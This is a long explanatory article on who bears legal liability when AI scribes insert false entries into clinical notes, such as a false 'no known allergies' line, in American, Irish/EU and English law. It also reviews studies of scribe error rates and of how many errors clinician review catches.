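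In England, the safety standard DCB0160 requires an NHS organisation to prepare a safety case, a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the tool. The law firm Bird & Bird says each organisation remains responsible for its purchasing decisions even if the supplier is on NHS England's register of scribe suppliers. Suppliers certify themselves for that register, and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. Breaching DCB0160 doesn't automatically prove negligence, but a trust with no hazard log would find it hard to show that it had considered false allergy entries.

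### How state indemnity works

A patient injured in an English NHS hospital normally sues the NHS trust, not the doctor. NHS Resolution, a public body, handles the claim and pays it through the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, which the trusts fund with annual contributions. A similar state scheme has covered NHS work in general practice since April 2019. Neither scheme pays for a doctor's defence before the General Medical Council, which is one reason doctors still join defence organisations.

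Ireland's State Claims Agency runs a comparable scheme for public hospitals, but GPs there buy their own cover. The doctor in the penicillin case would therefore be unlikely to pay the damages personally in either Leeds or Dublin.

State indemnity changes who pays the patient, but the patient still has to prove the same things. It doesn't protect the vendor, so NHS Resolution could pay the patient and then try to recover part of the money from the vendor. Because these schemes exist for clinical negligence, it is less clear that they cover a claim that every clinician behaved reasonably and only the software failed.

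### Is software a product in American law?

A patient who sues the vendor for negligence must show that it didn't take reasonable care in designing or testing the scribe. *Strict product liability* is more attractive to patients, because the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. But courts developed strict liability for physical goods. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most American decisions, and two editions of the Restatement of Torts (an influential summary of the case law), suggest that computerised information isn't a product.

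This is partly because of case law about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one. A scribe vendor would compare the false note to the encyclopedia, and the patient would reply that the complaint is about the software that produced the note.

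Courts have recently given that reply more support. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. But Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes courts as still reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only informs or advises. The answer for scribes will probably vary by state.

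A patient who won that argument would still have a lot to prove. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, inside and outside health care. Patients struggled when they could show only that the software had made an error, without identifying the design flaw that caused it. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. A scribe adds another difficulty because it may produce a different note each time it processes the same conversation.

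The penicillin patient could identify a safer design more easily than most. The vendor could have built the tool to leave the allergy field blank unless someone discussed allergies, or to make the doctor confirm that line separately. The patient wouldn't need to explain how the language model chose its words to show that either design would have been safer.

A vendor that has kept its scribe outside device regulation also lacks a defence that some device makers have. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety, and the scribe has no such approval.

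### Does the doctor's signature protect the vendor?

The vendor's most natural defence is that the doctor was supposed to catch the error. It would argue that the doctor's careless review was a *superseding cause*, a later act that replaces the vendor's mistake as the legal cause of the injury.

The closest case is the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). In April 2016 a surgeon, Alexandria Booth, removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea. She wanted staff to monitor his oxygen continuously starting that afternoon, and entered the order in Cerner's record software at 4:34 p.m. When she chose "once" from a menu, the software moved the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The entry screen still showed 4:34 p.m.

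The start time the software would follow appeared on a second screen, where Booth had to approve her orders. This order was the last of 30, and she would have had to scroll through several screens to see its details. The software let her approve all 30 at once, and she did. Staff found no problem when they checked Taylor at about 5 a.m., but they missed his next check. At about 10:30 Booth found him unresponsive, and he suffered permanent brain damage.

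His grandmother settled with the hospital and Booth's employer and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, partly because her experts hadn't ruled out the surgeon, nurses and hospital as causes. The appeals court reversed by two votes to one and sent the case back for trial. Under Virginia law, an injury can have several legal causes, and the claimant doesn't have to rule out the others. Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence caused the injury without Cerner contributing "in the slightest degree". A later mistake can't be a superseding cause if the defendant's own negligence set it in motion.

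That reasoning would help the penicillin patient. The scribe's false line led to the doctor's mistake, and it was foreseeable that a hurried doctor would miss it. A vendor that tells customers to check every draft would struggle to argue that it didn't expect errors. The court also held that a jury could find Cerner's design defective even though the software had government certification for "safety-enhanced design", because the experts relied on separate industry standards for preventing user errors.

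*Lowe* still falls far short of settling the scribe case. The opinion applies one state's law, and because it is unpublished, it doesn't bind later courts even in that circuit. It held only that a jury should hear the evidence, not that Cerner was liable. Cerner's software also displayed a misleading time on one screen, whereas the scribe put "no known allergies" in plain view of a doctor who had heard the patient say otherwise. A jury might find that difference decisive, particularly if the note was short.

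The Alabama Supreme Court was more favourable to a developer in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used HeartWise's screening software, which reported that his heart ultrasound was in the normal range. Sampson died weeks later of a different congenital heart condition. The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. According to Hogan Lovells, it held that the developer owed no duty regarding scan interpretation or diagnosis, because its licence left those tasks to the clinic.

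A scribe vendor would cite *Sampson* to show the value of a clause requiring clinicians to verify every note. But the court revived a fraud claim that the patient's widow had brought against HeartWise, because there was substantial evidence that her husband had relied on the company's statements about its programme. Its brochure promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A licence that gives doctors the final decision may therefore protect a developer from a negligence claim but not from a fraud claim over its marketing.

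The American Medical Association wants legislators to move more responsibility to vendors. In a brief described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), it argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they have so little control over how organisations build and deploy it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that the association had since adopted a policy calling for laws to protect doctors who use AI products as intended. The association also wants hospitals and others to answer for harmful errors that result when they require staff to use a particular product.

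Even that protection might not cover the doctor in the penicillin case, because using a scribe as intended includes reading the draft, and this doctor only skimmed it.

### Texas and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' condition and drafts clinical notes for hospital staff. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company advertised that the software did this for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". The Texas Attorney General said in September 2024 that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

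Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised error rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two rates are equal. A hospital can learn little from either without a definition of "severe" and a unit of measurement, since one error per 100,000 words is very different from one per 100,000 summaries. If the unit was a summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident in the claim. A hallucination rate might also ignore omissions, so a summary that left out a patient's penicillin allergy could count as error-free.

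After an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Attorney General Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. His office didn't publish a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate, so the case never established how often the software hallucinated.

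The two sides agreed on an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a set of promises that the state files in court. According to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024), the main terms require Pieces to clearly disclose its accuracy measures in its marketing, tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses, and make no false or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy or how Pieces measures it. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces can have an independent auditor substantiate its figures instead of explaining what they mean.

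The agreement includes no fine or admission of wrongdoing. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces stressed that this was not a financial settlement. The company also told the HIPAA Journal that Paxton's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, until 2029, with periodic monitoring by the state, although Pieces said Texas could rescind it on request after one year.

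Regulators have since pursued other AI companies over their advertising. In August 2025 Paxton began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised 98% accuracy for software that detects AI-written text. The commission said that tests had shown 53% accuracy.

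The Pieces case is most useful to a hospital that has not yet signed a contract. The hospital can ask the vendor how it defined any error rate, how large the sample was and who the reviewers were, and write the answers into the agreement. If the numbers turn out to be false, the hospital may have a claim for misrepresentation or breach of contract. Hospitals and patients received no money from the Pieces settlement.

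### The EU's new product liability law

In the EU, there will soon be little doubt that software is a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and, according to the European Parliament's summary, extends the definition of a product to software. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the things the directive covers, so a vendor can't avoid the directive by hosting its AI scribe in the cloud.

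The patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One false line doesn't necessarily make a scribe defective, because nobody can reasonably expect it to be perfect. The patient would have a stronger case arguing that the design was defective because it turned an empty heading into a reassuring statement. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including misuse that isn't unreasonable. The directive's introduction gives the example of a machine operator losing concentration, which seems similar to a doctor skimming the fortieth draft of the day.

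The vendor might reply that the note is information, which the directive's introduction says is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), under the old directive, the CJEU held that wrong health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The advice told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But the newspaper printed advice that somebody wrote, while a scribe's function is to write accurate notes. The patient's argument that the scribe failed to perform that function seems stronger than the vendor's, though no court has tested it.

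Several rules make the proof easier:

- If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the vendor fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume a defect. It must do the same if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use.
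- If the patient has proved a defect and the injury is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury.
- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. Disclosure also covers only evidence the vendor still has. Test results and error reports may still exist, but if the vendor deleted the audio on schedule, the patient will have to prove by other means that they mentioned penicillin.

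The doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient, because under Article 13 a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A "clinician must verify" clause therefore can't defeat the patient's claim, though it may help the vendor recover money from the hospital afterwards. The company that built the language model can be liable too if its model was a defective component. If an American vendor has no base in the EU, the patient may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative.

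The starting date will cause disputes about updated software. The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a scribe that the Dublin hospital installed in 2025 normally falls under the old law. But vendors often change cloud software. If a vendor replaces the scribe's language model in 2027, that might modify the scribe substantially enough to make it a new product under the directive. Courts will have to decide how large an update must be to have that effect.

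EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient can't normally enforce the directive itself against a private company. The patient's lawyer therefore has to start with the national statute.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof in negligence claims involving AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. The directive would probably have made little difference in the penicillin case, because the proposal's introduction excluded harm caused by a human's own assessment where the AI had only supplied information or advice, which is close to what happened there. Claims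 against doctors and hospitals will continue to depend on national negligence law. The patient in Dublin could therefore find it easier to prove a case against the vendor than against the hospital.

### Britain keeps the 1987 Act

The new directive doesn't apply in Leeds. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, based on the EU's old directive, also imposes liability without fault, but it defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Software on a disk may qualify, but software that a hospital downloads or uses through the cloud probably doesn't. The courts haven't settled the point under this Act. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, began reviewing product liability in 2025, partly because of digital products and AI.

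Until Parliament changes the Act, it is safer for the patient to sue in negligence. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who drank ginger beer that allegedly contained a decomposed snail, even though she had no contract with the manufacturer. The duty depended on there being no reasonable chance to inspect the drink before it reached her, and the bottle was opaque. A scribe vendor would argue that AI notes are different because the vendor expects a doctor to inspect every one.

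The patient's answer, much like the one in *Lowe*, is that an opportunity to inspect should protect the vendor only if the vendor could reasonably rely on the inspection to find the fault. If the vendor's own testing showed that doctors often miss false negative findings, the vendor would have trouble claiming that it relied on doctors to catch this one.

### How contracts move the cost

The contract between the hospital and the vendor can't take away the patient's claim against the hospital, but it often determines who finally bears the loss, mainly through three kinds of clause.

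Mello and Guha suggest that contracts include *indemnities*, which are promises to cover the other side's losses. Developers would pay for errors in a model's output, and hospitals for errors that result from poor deployment or misuse. They believed in 2024 that hospitals could get such terms because many developers were competing for their business. The split is sensible, but the penicillin case involves both kinds of error. The hospital would blame the false output, and the developer would call signing an unread draft misuse. A better clause would specify what happens when both occur, for instance by dividing the loss equally.

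A *liability cap* limits what the vendor pays, often to the fees from the previous twelve months. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year for the scribe and a court awards the patient $1 million. Even if the vendor were entirely to blame, the hospital might recover only $200,000. Hospitals therefore often ask for a higher cap, or none, for injuries to patients. Even a generous indemnity is worth little if a small start-up can't pay it. Mello and Guha recommend minimum insurance requirements in the contract, and Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance.

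The third is the clause that requires clinicians to verify the output, like the one in Microsoft's terms for Dragon Copilot. If nobody checked the draft, the vendor can say that the hospital broke the contract. Such clauses are reasonable in principle because the doctor heard the patient, but less so when the vendor advertises the product mainly on the time it saves. The hospital could cite that advertising to argue that the vendor knew how quickly doctors would read the drafts.

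English law limits some of these clauses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude its liability to people injured or killed by its negligence. Courts can also strike down an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms with another business. A clause that only decides which of two businesses pays for a patient's injury is usually easier to defend. Courts will have less sympathy for a large NHS trust with its own lawyers than for a GP practice that clicked "accept".

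### Dividing the loss in the penicillin case

The table assumes that the hospital employs both doctors, that the patient can prove what they said, and that the scribe went on the Irish market after the new rules took effect.

| Party | United States | Ireland | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two doctors | Liable if negligent; the hospital or an insurer usually pays | Liable if negligent; state indemnity pays in a public hospital | Liable if negligent; NHS Resolution pays for the trust |
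| Hospital | Liable for its staff and its own failures | Same | Same |
| Vendor | Negligence claim possible; strict liability depends on the state | Liable without fault if the scribe was defective | Negligence claim possible; the 1987 Act probably doesn't apply |
| Model developer | Liable only if the patient can trace the injury to its own fault or defect | Liable if the model was a defective component | Negligence claim possible but difficult |
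| Main unsettled question | Does the doctor's review protect the vendor? | Does this error make the scribe defective? | Could the vendor rely on the doctor to catch it? |

Suppose the patient's damages are 1 million in the local currency, and a court attributes 50% of the responsibility to the doctor who signed, 15% to the colleague, 10% to the hospital for poor testing and 25% to the vendor. These percentages are invented, and another judge or jury could easily choose others. The hospital's share is 75%, or 750,000, because it answers for both doctors as well as its own testing.

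In an American state where each wrongdoer owes the full amount, the patient can collect the whole million from the hospital, which then seeks 250,000 from the vendor. If their contract caps that claim at 200,000, the hospital bears 800,000. Many states have restricted this rule of full liability. In some of them, the patient would collect 750,000 from the hospital and have to pursue the vendor separately for the rest, with a claim over software that is difficult to prove.

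In Dublin, if a court found the scribe defective, the patient could demand the full million from either the hospital or the vendor. Whichever paid could seek a contribution from the other. Their contract might affect that claim, but the patient wouldn't have to wait for it to be settled. In Leeds, NHS Resolution would probably pay the patient in full and then decide whether a quarter of the money was worth suing the vendor for. It might well decide against suing if the trust had agreed to a low cap on the vendor's liability.

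If the doctor had reviewed the draft carefully and the colleague had asked a question that the patient was too ill to answer, the American or English patient might have no negligent clinician to sue and would then need to prove that the hospital or vendor had been careless. The Irish patient could still recover damages from the vendor without proving that anyone had been careless.

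## Does clinician review catch the errors?

Clinicians catch some errors in AI-drafted text but probably miss many others. In the most relevant experiment so far, doctors overlooked about two-thirds of faulty drafts, although these were replies to patients' messages, not notes of a visit the doctor had just finished. Nearly every rule in the earlier sections depends on reviewers doing better than that. Vendors' licences require a clinician to check the draft, the MHRA relies on that check in leaving scribes outside device law, and California does not require its disclaimer on a letter that a clinician has read.

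*From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 article about trainee doctors, points out that human review works only if the reviewer is good at finding errors and the review takes place. Several studies offer indirect evidence on both conditions, so the article slightly overstates the gap when it argues that the published evidence addresses neither. But most research on scribes has measured how much time they save, and the studies that count errors usually stop before the doctor signs the note.

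### How often are the drafts wrong?

Researchers have reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for AI summaries of medical text, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. The lowest figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments on transcripts of mock consultations, mostly with a version of GPT-4 from 2023, and recruited 50 doctors to check the 450 notes it produced. The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes had no support in the transcript, and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the notes left out.

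These percentages look small because they are rates per sentence. A note had about 29 sentences, so the tool produced about one unsupported sentence for every two or three notes and nearly four omissions per note. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of the omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing its own documentation tool.

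Asgari and colleagues also showed that the number of errors depends heavily on the instructions a vendor gives the model. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none. But when the model was asked to extract a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose to 25, compared with four in an earlier version. Some of the better instructions told the model always to document whether the patient had drug allergies. Such an instruction could produce the false line in the penicillin case unless the model is also allowed to write "not mentioned", as it was in these experiments.

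*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI scribe in real use at UC Davis Health in California in July and August 2024. The 31 doctors in the pilot rated 356 of the drafts it wrote for them, and reported omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another stated that a patient had diabetes. The doctors were volunteers, the software is now more than two years old, and the survey could count only the errors that doctors noticed.

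*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent audit. Its lead author works at the AI evaluation company Composo. The researchers ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two further AI review steps tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the figure was 24.8%.

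The largest group of errors in that audit concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. In another, the patient's answer was inaudible and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could have led doctors to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

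*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. It got only 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong, but one of those errors closely resembled the one in the penicillin case. The scribe recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

Measured error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error, which may be Fox and colleagues' most useful finding for a hospital. They had an AI model review the same possible errors twice, and it upheld 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates unless the vendors counted in the same way, and it can't tell from these studies whether scribes improved between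 2024 and 2026.

### Notes written by people

Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in each clinical note written by a person. They say that their best AI set-ups did better, but they mostly compare the *major* errors in the AI notes with *all* the errors in the human notes. Including minor omissions, their two best set-ups left out 3.4 and 2.2 items per note. Both figures are still below four, but different reviewers counted the omissions in the AI and human notes. When the team asked clinicians to write notes from transcripts, those notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

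In a larger comparison, researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher in every case. The gap was widest for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

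The test put the software at a disadvantage. NEJM Clinician points out that two of the five visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one both speakers wore masks. The clinicians also had nothing to do but write the note, which is not how most doctors work. The rating scale is another weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes hardly agreed. The exact scores are therefore doubtful, but the finding that people wrote better notes is more convincing because they scored higher for all five visits.

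Even if AI scribes and doctors made the same number of mistakes, catching them would involve different work. A doctor typing a note has to think of each statement before writing it, while a doctor reviewing a draft has to notice false statements in text that already reads well and omissions in text that looks complete. Jennifer Geetter of McDermott told Healthcare Dive that when a patient says something unclear, an AI scribe settles the ambiguity without telling the doctor, whereas a human assistant would be more comfortable asking.

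### What do reviewers notice?

In the closest experimental test of this question, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

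Doctors might catch more errors in a scribe's note than in an inbox message, because they heard the conversation and can compare the draft with what they remember. But a note is longer than a message and a clinic produces twenty notes a day, so they might also miss more. The inbox experiment is a better guide to discharge summaries than to scribes' notes, because the doctor who signs a summary may have to look up most of the facts.

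A study of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested software that summarises patients' hospital stays. Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, but also rated them more complete. The trainees' lighter editing therefore does not show that the AI drafts needed less correction.

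This makes data on editing hard to interpret. At UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft, and they changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied figures. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some unedited drafts must have been fine, since doctors had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. And a doctor who rewrites half a note to suit their own style can still leave a false allergy line in place. A hospital could use these figures to find doctors who almost never change anything and compare a few of their notes with the recordings.

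Clinicians sometimes reject AI text altogether. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the system logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply, so it also gave staff more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors suggests correcting such drafts may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. An AI scribe's draft note is harder to discard than a suggested reply to a short message, because the doctor would then have to write the whole note from memory.

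Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the vendor's notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. The software may have flagged harmless wording, or the clinicians may have missed about three-quarters of the problems. Either way, a hospital that relies on clinicians to report errors will probably get a much lower count than one that audits its notes.

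### Time saved and time to check

Two randomised trials have measured how much time scribes save. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working for two months. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while DAX users showed no significant saving. Doctors in both scribe groups used the tool in about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effect.

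*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) tested Abridge's scribe with 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. The scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing in an eight-hour day, after the researchers removed some extreme values. A non-randomised study at five centres found a saving of 16 minutes a day, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half their visits saved about three times as much time as other users, but only 32% of users used it that often.

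For a doctor who sees 16 patients a day, saving 16 minutes means saving one minute per visit. That minute is left after the checking doctors already did, so spending one more minute reading each note carefully would use up the whole saving. Clinics may also want the time for extra patients. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2% with a scribe, but visits were not significantly shorter.

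Doctors may still want a scribe that saves no time, because it lets them look at the patient instead of the screen. The Los Angeles trial found signs of less burnout and a lighter workload with both products, including the one that saved no significant time. A hospital could let doctors spend the extra minute on checking if it bought the scribe for this reason, but not if it bought it to fit more patients into the day.

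Neither trial tested whether doctors caught errors. The Los Angeles researchers asked doctors how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was "occasionally". Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The Wisconsin team had an AI model score 7,966 notes for accuracy, and the average was 4.44, close to the top of the scale. That average doesn't measure how often a note contained a dangerous error. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, judged safety by asking clinicians to audit their own notes, so they could easily have missed the same errors they overlooked when signing.

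### Can software check the software?

A note checker isn't affected by fatigue, and it can compare every line of a draft with the transcript. It works best on statements that are already in the note. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record assessed the statements in hospital summaries, and its verdicts matched those of clinicians on 93.2% of them. Checkers seem worse at detecting omissions, which are the most common error in many audits. Fox and colleagues discuss this problem, which they call "omission blindness", in a companion paper.

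"No known allergies" is a statement that can be checked against the transcript, so a checker would have a good chance of catching the error if the transcript were correct. If speech recognition had garbled the word "penicillin", the checker would detect no conflict between the transcript and the note.

The audit of the three scribes also shows how many warnings a checker might produce. The first AI search flagged 13,678 possible errors, or about 24 per note. Removing the unimportant ones left about ten per note, and the strict review left about one. A busy doctor is unlikely to read 24 warnings per note, but the strict review discarded real errors. When two clinicians checked samples, a physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors that had passed the review, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine.

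The researchers note that this may be because clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. If so, a checker that raised false alarms could lead doctors to change correct notes, and asking doctors to confirm its warnings would not reveal the problem.

Another approach is to make it easier for doctors to check the AI's work. After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in an AI summary to the original clinical note so that doctors could verify it quickly. This should help most with hallucinations, since an invented fact has no proper source, but it doesn't help doctors notice facts that the summary leaves out. Nobody appears to have measured how many errors doctors and checkers catch together. They may catch fewer than expected if doctors read drafts less carefully because a checker has already approved them.

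### How many errors get through?

A rough estimate needs only one line of arithmetic:

Errors left = notes × serious errors per note × (1 − share caught)

The studies above let us estimate the number of serious errors per note. Doctors at UC Davis reported 23 errors with either of the two highest severity ratings in 356 drafts, or 0.065 per note. One of the best set-ups that Asgari and colleagues tested made two major errors in 25 notes, or 0.08 per note. Fox and colleagues estimate that their findings represent about 265 separate errors in 565 notes. They rated 77% of the findings critical, which suggests about 0.36 critical errors per note.

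In the inbox experiment, clinicians caught one-third of the errors. A more hopeful guess, based on the UC Davis editing data, is about 85%. Doctors there left 14.9% of drafts unedited, so they can't have corrected any errors in those. The guess assumes that serious errors are equally common in all drafts and that doctors fix every one in the drafts they edit. The table applies both figures to 100,000 notes.

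| Source of the error rate | Serious errors in the drafts | Left if doctors catch 85% | Left if doctors catch one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 6,500 | 970 | 4,300 |
| Asgari and colleagues, one of the best set-ups | 8,000 | 1,200 | 5,300 |
| Fox and colleagues | 36,000 | 5,400 | 24,000 |

The highest result is about 25 times the lowest, so readers can't use the table to predict what will happen at a particular hospital. The results differ partly because the UC Davis figure counts errors that risked serious harm, while the other two studies included anything that could plausibly have changed a patient's care. The 85% figure may be too low, since doctors probably left many drafts unchanged because they were correct. Still, even on the most favourable of these assumptions, a doctor who signs 4,000 notes a year would miss about 39 serious errors.

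Most of those errors would never injure anyone. The next clinician may ask the right question, the patient may notice the mistake, or the false line may never affect care. In the Los Angeles trial, doctors used a scribe in about 15,000 visits and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. That is reassuring, but the trial lasted only two months, and a false allergy entry can stay in a record for years before anyone prescribes the drug.

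### Should the signer carry the responsibility?

One argument for keeping the signing clinician responsible is that the clinician, unlike the vendor, heard the patient. John Mafi, the senior researcher on the Los Angeles trial, says the technology needs "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance". Responsibility also gives the doctor a reason to read the draft. If a signature had no consequences, even fewer errors would be found, and the next clinician would have no one to ask what a sentence meant.

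This argument is strongest for a short visit that the doctor writes up at once, and weaker when the doctor never had the correct information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with an interpreter who made 20 mistakes. The scribes carried 55% and 60% of them into the note. For mistakes in relaying the patient's own words, the figures were 80% and 100%. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would remember the same wrong answer that appears in the draft. Memory may also become less dependable as doctors write less. epocrates summarises a review that mentions anecdotal reports of weaker recall of patients among clinicians who rely heavily on AI documentation.

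Critics reply that people are bad at finding errors in text that is nearly always right. At UC Davis, about 95% of drafts had no serious error, and a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) calls this the problem, because a doctor who finds nothing wrong in draft after draft is tempted to stop looking. *From authoring to editing* cites researchers who argue that hospitals have underestimated how much mental effort the review takes. The doctor can't do much about this, because the vendor decides how the draft looks and when to update the model, and the hospital decides how many patients the doctor sees. The Wisconsin team noted that it had no control over changes to its scribe and no guarantee of being told about them.

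This leaves the doctor in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which happened after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation.

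The comparison only partly fits the doctor in the penicillin case. The pilots had minutes to act, while a doctor can usually reread a note before signing it. The doctor is also unlikely to pay the patient's compensation personally, though their licence and reputation are more at risk.

Much of this dispute depends on what share of errors doctors catch when they review notes, which nobody has measured. If careful doctors catch 95% of false allergy lines, missing one is some evidence that the doctor was careless. If they catch a third, most competent doctors would have made the same mistake, and disciplining one of them would do little to make the next note safer. The share probably varies a lot by type of error, and it is reasonable to expect more of a doctor checking an allergy entry than of one looking for a missing detail in a two-page summary.

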